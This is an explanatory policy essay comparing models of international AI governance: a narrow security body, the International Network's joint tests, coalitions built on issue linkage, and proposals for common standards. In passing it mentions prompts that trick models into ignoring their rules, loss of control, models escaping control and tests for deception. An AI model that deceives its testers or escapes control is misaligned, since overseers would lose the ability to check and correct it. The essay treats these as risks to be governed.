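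The article argues from history that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all started with narrow, practical measures. The nuclear example partly fits, since the first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield notes. Aviation is a worse example, because governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules with a single global framework, as Finlay (2026) points out in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.

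### Why a large institution might fail

A more cautious argument comes from *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which asks whether one global institution should govern AI. The paper defines centralisation as the degree to which a single body coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

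They see two clear advantages in centralisation. A central body has more political power. The WTO, for example, is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Taking part in one forum is also cheaper than taking part in many, which matters most to poorer states and civil society groups.

The first disadvantage of a broader body is slowness. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues use these figures to show that adding participants slows negotiations. But the Uruguay round also covered services and intellectual property, and this longer agenda may explain much of the delay. If so, the figures would support limiting the number of issues as much as limiting the number of members.

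Central institutions can also break or stagnate when circumstances change. A company that wants to influence the rules has only one body to lobby. If that body fails, everything it oversees suffers at once, and if it survives but achieves little, it may block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues call being locked into a bad structure "a fate worse than fragmentation".

A narrow mandate protects against some of this, because less depends on one body. But it could also make the body less able to respond to pressures outside its established mission, which is one cause of brittleness. A short list of risks written in 2026 could leave out the danger that matters in 2030. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation, expiry dates or a modular design that lets members add parts later.

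They also describe the familiar trade-off between depth and breadth (the number of participants). For example, negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the US later left anyway.

A narrow scope could partly ease the tension between strict rules and wide membership, because more states may join if they can accept strict rules on one subject without signing up to a whole package. Cihon and colleagues cite a proposal to regulate military AI through separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least a few.

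Dividing the work among separate bodies can also lead to conflicting policies, as happened with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, even though HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to correct this. Something similar could happen in AI if a security body discouraged the release of open-weight models while a development body promoted them.

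### The Network in practice

The nearest working example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared ways to interpret the tests, and inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

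In the members' first joint test, run before the launch, the US, the UK and Singapore gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the same three public tests. On school mathematics, Singapore's team first measured 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. After comparing code and transcripts, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how the teams' software extracted the model's answers and how much text each team let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, where the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

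These tests exposed a serious problem for any agreement on severe risks, even though they did not involve weapons. If a treaty required extra safeguards for models that scored above 80%, two honest governments could test the same model and disagree about whether the safeguards applied. A small technical group found the cause of the mathematics gap within weeks, which supports the claim that specialists work well on a well-defined problem.

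The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes newly translated over 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and this gap appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little training data.

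The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. In the Singapore-led work, agents behaved safely in about 60 to 70% of cases even in the best combinations of model and risk, while the comparable figure for conversations in the earlier exercise was about 99%. The two exercises used different models and small datasets, so the drop is only a rough indication. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about a quarter of the agents' cases, usually because the judges were more lenient.

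These results are useful, but they support only part of the argument for a narrow body. Although the Network's task, testing, is narrow, it has never limited itself to severe risks. Synthetic content was one of its three topics at launch, according to MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety*. The Network's multilingual test included plagiarism and tax evasion.

The Network's record on speed is mixed. It published its first full guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no public record of joint exercises after July 2025.

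The published exercises also show little about sharing confidential information, because they relied mostly on open models and public tests. Governments have shared more sensitive results bilaterally. In 2024 the UK's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

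That arrangement proved fragile. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. The administration reversed the policy in October, again allowing the British institute to test models before release. Asked whether the new access would last, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narrowing a body's agenda would not remove Britain's dependence on American technology.

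### What the Network's change of name removed

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name. The UK became its coordinator; the US had been the first chair. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and links public trust in AI to adoption, jobs and business growth.

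The US had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute's consortium of outside organisations dropped the word in 2026 but kept a group on chemical and biological security, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes. Dropping the word does not prove that the work has stopped, so the Network's output is better evidence than its name of whether it still works on safety.

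The main output so far is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent testers. It covers automated tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers, and most of these measure what a model can do. Several other kinds of test fall outside it:

- **Red-teaming** checks whether an attacker can get round a model's safeguards.
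- **Propensity tests** measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- **Uplift studies** measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, compared with what they could do using, for example, an internet search.
- **Agent tests** examine how a model uses tools and carries out long tasks.

Uplift studies and tests of a model's tendencies are among the most important tests for severe risks. An automated quiz can show that a model knows a lot of virology, but an uplift study is needed to find out whether a novice could do anything dangerous with that knowledge. Judging the risk of loss of control requires evidence about a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

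The change therefore narrowed the Network's work to measurement and removed safety from its stated purpose, though members could still work on safety. The guide lists assessing the risk of cyber misuse as one possible reason to run a test, and allows for later guidance on the excluded methods. After the Seoul meeting in July, the members planned to work next on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the Network does not yet offer governments an agreed way to test for weapons uplift or loss of control.

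The new focus may have helped to keep the US involved. American officials took no part in the July 2025 exercise, but they hosted the December meeting where members confirmed the change. If so, giving up its explicit commitment to safety helped the Network keep the country that is home to the leading developers.

The way the US describes its role also makes the Network less inviting to China. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". A short agenda is not enough to bring in a rival if a leading member says it takes part to counter countries like that rival.

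### A separate body for each task

A related view is that a narrow security body should be one of several institutions, each with a different task. Belfield proposes four. National regulators would assess risks before companies trained the largest models and test the models before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safeguards and monitor whether regulators and developers followed them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The US and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

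The four would have different members but depend on one another. The agency, for example, would have little power of its own to make a state comply, so it would rely on the threat of the state losing access to chips. Belfield thinks this could work because chip production is concentrated. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

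The Carnegie Endowment's paper predicts a looser arrangement, which it calls a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes and no authority over one another. Together, they would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. A narrow body would contribute mainly to collective security, though the Network's work also contributes to scientific understanding and standards.

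The paper gives three reasons for dividing the work. AI requires progress on several issues at once. The right members vary by subject, so a security group might need only a few capable states while a body for sharing benefits should be open to all. And groups can start with non-binding agreements where a treaty would take too long.

Because nobody is in charge, however, the institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and dissatisfied states can set up competing bodies. The paper describes climate governance as a working regime complex and presents cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can fragment one.

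The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, fitted this division of labour. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the summit's focus on extreme risks complemented broader work at the UN, the OECD and the G20. The arrangement did not last, because later summits took on many of those broader subjects.

### What states without frontier developers would gain

One objection to a narrow body is that most states have no frontier developer to regulate or model to test, so they would take on obligations while the US, China and a few others made the important decisions.

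The Network's own exercises support this worry. Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of the ten members in the three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from labelling answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff co-authored both reports. Yet Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

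The division of labour also affected quality. In the exercise on agents, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice those errors had the least control over the tools. A stricter mandate could make membership even less attractive to countries in this position, because the fraud tested in Kenya's tasks would probably not count as a severe risk.

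Supporters of a narrow body can reply that prevention is a public good, so Kenya would benefit whether or not it joined. That gives Kenya a good reason to want the body to exist, but little reason to join or to spend money complying with its rules.

Strategic Foresight Group offers a stronger reply, which it calls demand-side governance. A state that controls a large market, public purchasing or energy supplies can make safety a condition of selling AI there, even if it develops no frontier models. Brazil and South Africa have large markets, and the United Arab Emirates invests heavily in AI infrastructure. If such states coordinated their demands, developers would have to take them into account. But a small, poor country has much less leverage than Brazil.

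A third option is to keep the same short list of risks but change who does the work. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would give Kenya's institute skills it could use on models deployed in Kenya. The leading members would give up little when the models are open, as most have been in the exercises so far. Sharing access to an unreleased American model would be much harder, as even the UK has found.

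### Where security meets the market

The appeal to market power leads to another objection, that severe risks cannot be separated neatly from economic rules. Demand-side governance works through certification, purchasing rules and insurance requirements, so a security body that relied on these would soon be discussing which companies may sell what, and on what terms.

Access raises the same difficulty, since Washington's June order against Anthropic was both a security measure and a trade restriction. Belfield's proposal goes further by making access to chips depend on safety regulation. His agency would also both prevent unsafe development and spread the benefits of frontier AI. He takes this dual mandate from the IAEA, whose statute commits it to promoting the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The IAEA's early safeguards were narrow, but it offered states more than inspections from the start.

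Defenders of a narrow mandate can answer that a safety rule may have economic effects without its makers having to negotiate economic policy. Nuclear inspections, for example, affect the cost of power stations, but inspectors don't set electricity prices. Sundeep Waslekar, the Strategic Foresight Group report's main author, wants the thresholds used only to prevent the gravest risks. Other institutions could then handle benefit-sharing and market access, as in Carnegie's regime complex.

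The strength of this case depends on what the body does. Members can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, or on what to report after a model escapes control, without settling who may sell AI to whom. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are discussing is limited in this way. Rules that can delay a release are much harder to separate from economic and political disputes, because a company loses revenue during a delay and its government may lose a lead over a rival. Each side would have reason to suspect the other of using safety tests to slow it down, and a body confined to security could offer nothing in return for the loss.

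## The case for a broad coalition that bargains across issues

A broader group could offer governments chips, market access or military help to make up for what they lose by accepting safety commitments. Its supporters hope such trades will win commitments that governments would otherwise refuse.

### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a broad coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks AI could soon become the main source of any country's military and economic power. In his comparison, a country with powerful AI could face one that is three years behind as Marines from the Second World War would face medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to build AI together according to their common values and gradually draw in the rest of the world. The coalition would work in six fields:

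1. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, and together deny them to adversaries.
2. They would coordinate their rules on AI's risks, so that companies could work to compatible standards. Their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse.
3. They would use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's benefits, for example by harmonising medical approvals.
4. They would defend one another with AI, and against adversaries' AI, by producing cyber defences and drones and sharing intelligence.
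5. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
6. They would coordinate economic support, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

The safety rules would be fairly narrow. Amodei wants governments to require independent tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Many supporters of a narrow body would accept much the same list of dangers. The other five fields make the coalition broad and give governments more reasons to join.

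The coalition would begin with democracies that already agree on most things. It would then admit countries that agree with them less but are willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join. If some never do, he thinks the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

Chips suit this plan because they are a club good, meaning the coalition can supply them to members and deny them to outsiders. Safety is much harder to withhold, so a coalition that offered nothing else would give countries little reason to accept the obligations of membership.

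A country's willingness to meet strict entry conditions is also evidence that it intends to cooperate. Koremenos and colleagues point out that a state looking for a free ride will avoid a group that requires real changes before admission. The WTO, for example, makes applicants bring their economic rules into line with its own. Amodei's condition on repression could work in the same way, whereas Pax Silica requires so little that signing it is almost no evidence of a country's intentions.

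But Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a country qualifies, and even the US might not qualify. One of his safeguards would close a gap in American law that allows bulk analysis of personal data bought from private companies, so the US would have to change its own law first. Critics of such coalitions also object that limiting them to democracies excludes too many states.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a stake in the outcome. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and freer trade in AI within the coalition would bring it customers. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* (2026) reports that at Evian he asked leaders to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excludes China. Anthropic was then negotiating with the Trump administration over the order that had closed off its newest models,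 so it also had an urgent commercial interest in wider access. But Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block releases, including Anthropic's. Self-interest explains this less well, although large companies can afford the tests more easily than small ones.

### Two plans for middle powers

Amodei's coalition would depend heavily on the US. Shortly before the Delhi summit of February 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, suggested a group without the US or China. ECFR's *Capability club* names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as possible members. The US and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 leading AI models, against 13 from the rest of the world.

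Members of the club would cooperate in three ways. First, they would jointly research other ways of building AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world, in case present methods stall. Second, they would share computers. The EU would open its planned "gigafactories", a €20 billion programme of supercomputing centres, to partners that contributed money and gave Europeans access to their own machines. Third, they would offer countries in the global south an alternative to American and Chinese systems.

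ECFR leaves AI governance for later because most middle powers put innovation first, and Japan and India prefer light rules. The club could therefore be broad without doing any safety work. ECFR's judgement soon looked too pessimistic. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had jointly called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the effort, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The statement was only a call to action, but it shows that middle powers can discuss safety before they have built anything together.

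There is still a case for building first. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a private meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, where one policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips to give the call any weight.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, sets out a more ambitious plan for middle powers to build frontier models together. It argues that these countries otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they buy American or Chinese systems, their suppliers could copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they limit their use of AI to avoid this, they could fall behind economically and militarily.

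The plan makes economic sense because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. If ten countries split the cost of a $3 billion training run equally, each would pay $300 million and could run the finished model on its own computers.

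Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the leading developers:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| One computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

Both rows start from real cases, the training of xAI's Grok 4 and the cluster behind Grok 3, and assume that past growth continues, at 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times for clusters. The figures cover one run and one cluster, but a leading developer may pay for several in a year. The training figures also exclude salaries.

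*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a newer projection of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027, which puts the blueprint's figure near the top of the range. But it also cites a growth rate of 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from the blueprint's starting point to about $21 billion in 2028, roughly three times the blueprint's estimate. A government that joined would therefore be committing to costs that nobody can predict well.

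The blueprint distinguishes what members could do soon from what would take longer. They could begin with rented computers and public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 processors. By 2027 five European gigafactories would add more than 100,000 specialised chips each, and the project would need nearly all of those chips. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the US had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1.08 million in the US. The Straits Times still described the gigafactories as plans in June 2026, so the 2027 date looks optimistic.

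A few large facilities would bring researchers together, and members could contribute money, computers, data or staff. Appointed leaders would run the project under the governments' oversight, with enough freedom to act quickly. Abecassis and colleagues also want the project to invest in new methods, since it could not match American spending. They hope that a commitment to responsible development would attract researchers and push other developers to compete on safety, but the project could also become another competitor in the race.

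The plan's assumptions about talent and chips look weak. According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, but that total includes people who have already left for American companies and may not want to return. The project would also rely on chips from American companies, so Washington could stop it with the same kind of export controls it used against Anthropic.

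So far governments have often preferred to back companies at home. In autumn 2026, for example, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in its own developer Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The closest to a joint project is the Frontier AI Initiative of France, Germany and the European Commission. Before its launch, Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* described it as the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative, but its budget is still far smaller than a frontier developer's.

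In *The Moonshot*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argues that a country that wants its own frontier AI must compete using methods known to work, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He would rather see allies make deals with the US. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he proposes that they build data centres quickly and supply parts and manufacturing in return for access to American models. Chatham House likewise suggests that middle powers offer frontier companies their specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access.

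### How linking issues can produce a deal

Deals like these are examples of issue linkage. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that in most well-known cases, a country that was powerful on one issue used that power to get its way on another. ECFR sees this in Washington's use of its technological lead to press Britain for concessions on trade and regulation. But Tollison and Willett drew a second reason for linkage from the economics of exchange. If two countries care most about different issues, each can give way on the one that matters less to it, and both can gain.

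Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators can change during talks. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that leave every party better off than no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone.

An invented example shows how both can happen. One country hosts the leading AI companies, and its partner makes equipment that chip factories need. The numbers are each country's yearly gain or loss compared with no deal.

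| Issue | Host | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Safety inspections | −2 | +5 |
| Joint chip controls | +6 | −3 |
| **Both together** | **+4** | **+2** |
| A third issue | +1 | −3 |
| **All three together** | **+5** | **−1** |

Inspections would protect the partner from dangerous models, but they would delay the host's companies and expose some of their secrets, so the host would refuse them if they were the only issue. Chip controls would protect the host's lead over a rival but reduce the partner's sales, so the partner would refuse them on their own. If the two countries negotiate both issues together, the host gains 4 and the partner gains 2, so both have reason to sign.

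Now suppose the host also asks its partner to reserve some public contracts for the host's AI companies. The host gains 1 from this and the partner loses 3. The partner's total falls to −1, so it leaves unless the host compensates it.

The host could afford to pay, since it need only give the partner slightly more than 1. But it would do better to drop the demand. The third issue reduces the two countries' combined gain from 6 to 4, so no payment could leave both better off than with two issues. If countries can compensate each other, an issue belongs in the package only when the winners gain more from it than the losers lose.

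Real negotiators don't have a table like this. Each government has to guess what an issue is worth to the others, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own losses. Sebenius warned that complexity and the need for information could change the result of such calculations. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that Sebenius, Tollison and Willett all stressed the extra transaction costs, which are the time and effort needed to make and run a bigger deal.

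Koremenos and colleagues offer three conjectures about when states will widen an agreement's scope:

- Scope grows as more states with more varied interests take part, because they have more to trade. Rich countries that want environmental rules, for example, often offer poorer ones help with development and technology.
- It grows when the benefits of an issue go mainly to some states while others bear the costs. A second issue can then compensate the losers, as chip controls compensate the host in the example.
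- It grows when states have strong reasons to cheat. The US might resist pressure at home for a tariff on European wine because it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef.

The last of these may matter most for frontier AI. In the example, a host that stopped inspections would save 2 but lose 6 if the partner then dropped its chip controls. The threat works only if the partner can tell that inspections have stopped or become a formality, so linkage doesn't remove the need for verification.

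The paper follows these conjectures with a list of drawbacks. Extra issues take longer to negotiate, any member can hold up the whole deal to win more for itself, and a failure on one issue can spread to the rest. States should therefore add another issue only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

By this test, some of Amodei's six fields help his coalition more than others. Chips and defence give members something valuable to offer each other in return for accepting safety rules. Macroeconomic cooperation gives them less to offer, because if AI destroys jobs in many countries at once, most members will want help at the same time and few will be able to give it.

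### Evidence from alliances and climate clubs

The most direct evidence that linkage works comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945. He combined an existing database of alliances with new data on failed negotiations, because signed treaties alone can't show whether offers of trade helped. He then used statistical matching to compare talks in which someone offered trade with otherwise similar talks in which nobody did.

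He estimates that offering to include economic cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, for example from 50% to 86%.

A linked deal also has to last. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are or have recently been at war. These alliances are a hard test because invasion is likely, and allies may be tempted to abandon a state that an enemy could soon occupy. Poast found that trade provisions made even these alliances more credible.

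Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured. Governments that already expected to reach a deal may have been more willing to offer trade, which would make the offers look more effective than they were. Poast's later book also gives more weight to other causes. According to ISSF, which published scholarly reviews of the book, it finds that talks tended to succeed when the parties agreed about whom they would fight and how. Talks were likely to fail when the parties' war plans clashed, especially if they had attractive alternatives.

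The direction of Poast's result probably carries over to AI better than its size. The alliance partners usually all wanted military support, and trade made the deal more appealing. In an AI coalition, some members might accept safety rules only to get chips. The book's findings also suggest that linkage would work best among countries that already agree about AI's dangers and about China. It would be less reliable between the US and China, or for a state that could easily turn to Chinese open-weight models.

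Climate economics provides evidence on a different part of Amodei's plan, the disadvantage of staying outside. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) studied free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own. He used economic theory and empirical modelling to look for stable coalitions, which no member would gain by leaving. He found that without penalties for outsiders, only coalitions that made minimal cuts were stable, but that small trade penalties could make a large coalition with deep cuts stable.

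The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* explains that Nordhaus favours a single tariff on everything that members import from outsiders, whatever its carbon content. Even a low tariff of this kind can change a country's decision about joining. Suppose, for illustration, that a country exports $500 billion of goods a year to club members and would have to spend $8 billion a year cutting its emissions if it joined. A 2% tariff could cost its exporters up to $10 billion a year, making it cheaper to join.

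The result comes from a model, and a real club would be harder to run. The Niskanen Center expects members to struggle even to agree on a carbon price, because the price depends partly on how much each country values the future.

In AI, refusing to sell chips or models would take the place of the tariff. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, would cut off states without certified safety regulation. Nordhaus's work supports the point that a club may need to penalise outsiders to hold together. But a tariff brings money to the countries that impose it, while a chip ban costs them sales, as the Dutch worry over ASML shows. Koremenos and colleagues argue that sanctions last only if the members who must apply them have an incentive to do so, and a chip ban gives them less incentive than a tariff does.

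Many of the safety commitments that other countries want would have to come from the US, because most of the leading developers are based there. A coalition can't penalise the US by withholding American chips. Its members would have to use what the US needs from them, such as Dutch and Japanese equipment or sites for data centres. Nordhaus's result therefore applies better to drawing hesitant countries into an American-led club than to getting the US to accept inspections.

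### The risk that one quarrel stops the safety work

The main objection to a linked bargain is that any other dispute in the coalition could disrupt safety work. In the invented example, the partner's equipment makers might persuade their government to abandon the chip controls. The host would then have a reason to end inspections, even though its models were as dangerous as before. A member could also threaten to stop sharing incident warnings until it got a better deal on trade.

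A dispute could begin outside the coalition's agenda. Leicht argues that when the US cut its allies off from Anthropic's models in June, it acted for domestic reasons and had not seriously considered the effect on them. An ally that had agreed to chip controls in exchange for access to those models would suddenly have lost what it had bargained for.

Supporters can reply that a coalition can negotiate issues together but keep the resulting work on separate tracks. The Helsinki negotiations between the Western and Soviet blocs in the 1970s sorted their subjects into "baskets". Trade agreements use escape clauses, which let a country suspend one obligation in special circumstances, such as a surge in steel imports, while keeping the rest. An AI coalition could let a member relax its chip controls for a year while inspections continued.

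Governments seem to value this kind of protection. In a student paper, Vaaßen notes that real agreements mostly ringfence issues, or keep them apart, even though most of the theory has concentrated on linkage. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2000) model the choice, with countries either making separate agreements with different partners or having to cover several issues in each one.

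But full separation would defeat the purpose of the bargain. If inspections had to continue whatever happened to the chip controls, the partner could drop the controls and keep its gain of 5, leaving the host with a loss of 2. A host that foresaw this would not sign the agreement.

Negotiators can avoid this problem by taking only the safety work that doesn't need a bargain out of the deal. This includes incident warnings and common testing methods. Inspections that can delay a release have to stay in.

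A notice period could still give inspections some protection. If members had to give six months' warning before stopping them, the host in the example would lose at most 1 while the two sides tried to settle their dispute, compared with a gain of 4 each year the deal held. Inspections would then survive a short dispute, but not a partner's permanent withdrawal.

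## The case for adding common standards and little else

Supporters of a middle position want a safety group to write common standards as well as run tests, while leaving chips, trade, jobs and defence to other bodies. They argue that tests protect nobody if governments can't compare the results or make developers act on them.

The conflicting mathematics scores in the Network's first joint test are good evidence for the first half of this argument. The second half is slightly too strong. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by the American and British institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems, although no common standard obliged the company to make them. But a less careful developer could have ignored the same results.

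### Four things called standards

People in this debate use the word "standards" for four different things, and some of them stretch a safety mandate much more than others.

The least controversial kind of standard is a **measurement method**, which sets out how to run a test and what to report with the result. OpenAI wants testers to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the result. These details matter because a model that fails a hacking test when given ten minutes might pass when given a day. A shared scale for the severity of incidents also belongs in this category. A safety group needs such methods to do its job, so they follow from its mandate.

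**Company safety processes** are rules for how a developer manages risk, such as the White House Accord that Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: a company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the auditors' reports.

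The accord is voluntary and has no technical standards for the auditors, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without learning whether those procedures would stop a dangerous model. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House, the companies promised on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Common process standards also follow from a safety mandate, as long as they address severe risks and don't become general rules on how to run a company.

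**Capability thresholds** are levels of ability at which somebody has to act. They can be used to determine which models need testing or what happens after a bad result. The second use is much harder to agree on, because it means choosing how much risk is acceptable and possibly telling a company to stop. OpenAI supports common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but a government that accepted one would lose some control over its own industry. Adding thresholds deepens a group's commitments without widening its scope.

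They also depend on the quality of the measurements. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. For now, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day. This suggests working on methods and processes first and release thresholds later.

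**Rules of market conduct** govern how companies treat competitors and customers. They might require a company that controls computing power to sell it to rivals on fair terms. These rules go beyond a safety mandate, because a company can shut out competitors without making any model more dangerous.

Safety rules can still affect competition. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win regulations that work as an anti-competitive "moat". That is a good reason to let competition authorities comment on draft safety standards.

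### The companies' offer to the G7

AI executives proposed common standards to the G7 leaders over lunch at Evian on 17 June 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of AI's risks and give governments a place to cooperate. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind and now its chair, wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, as Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports.

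Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. Chris Lehane of OpenAI hoped that common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models, which was a pressing concern after the US government's recent order against Anthropic.

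In a *Financial Times* article in July, Altman explicitly tied access to compliance. His forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Such a forum would therefore do more than add standards.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out a more detailed plan on 14 July. He would model the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency. The plan would work in stages:

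1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores high enough on them counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception.
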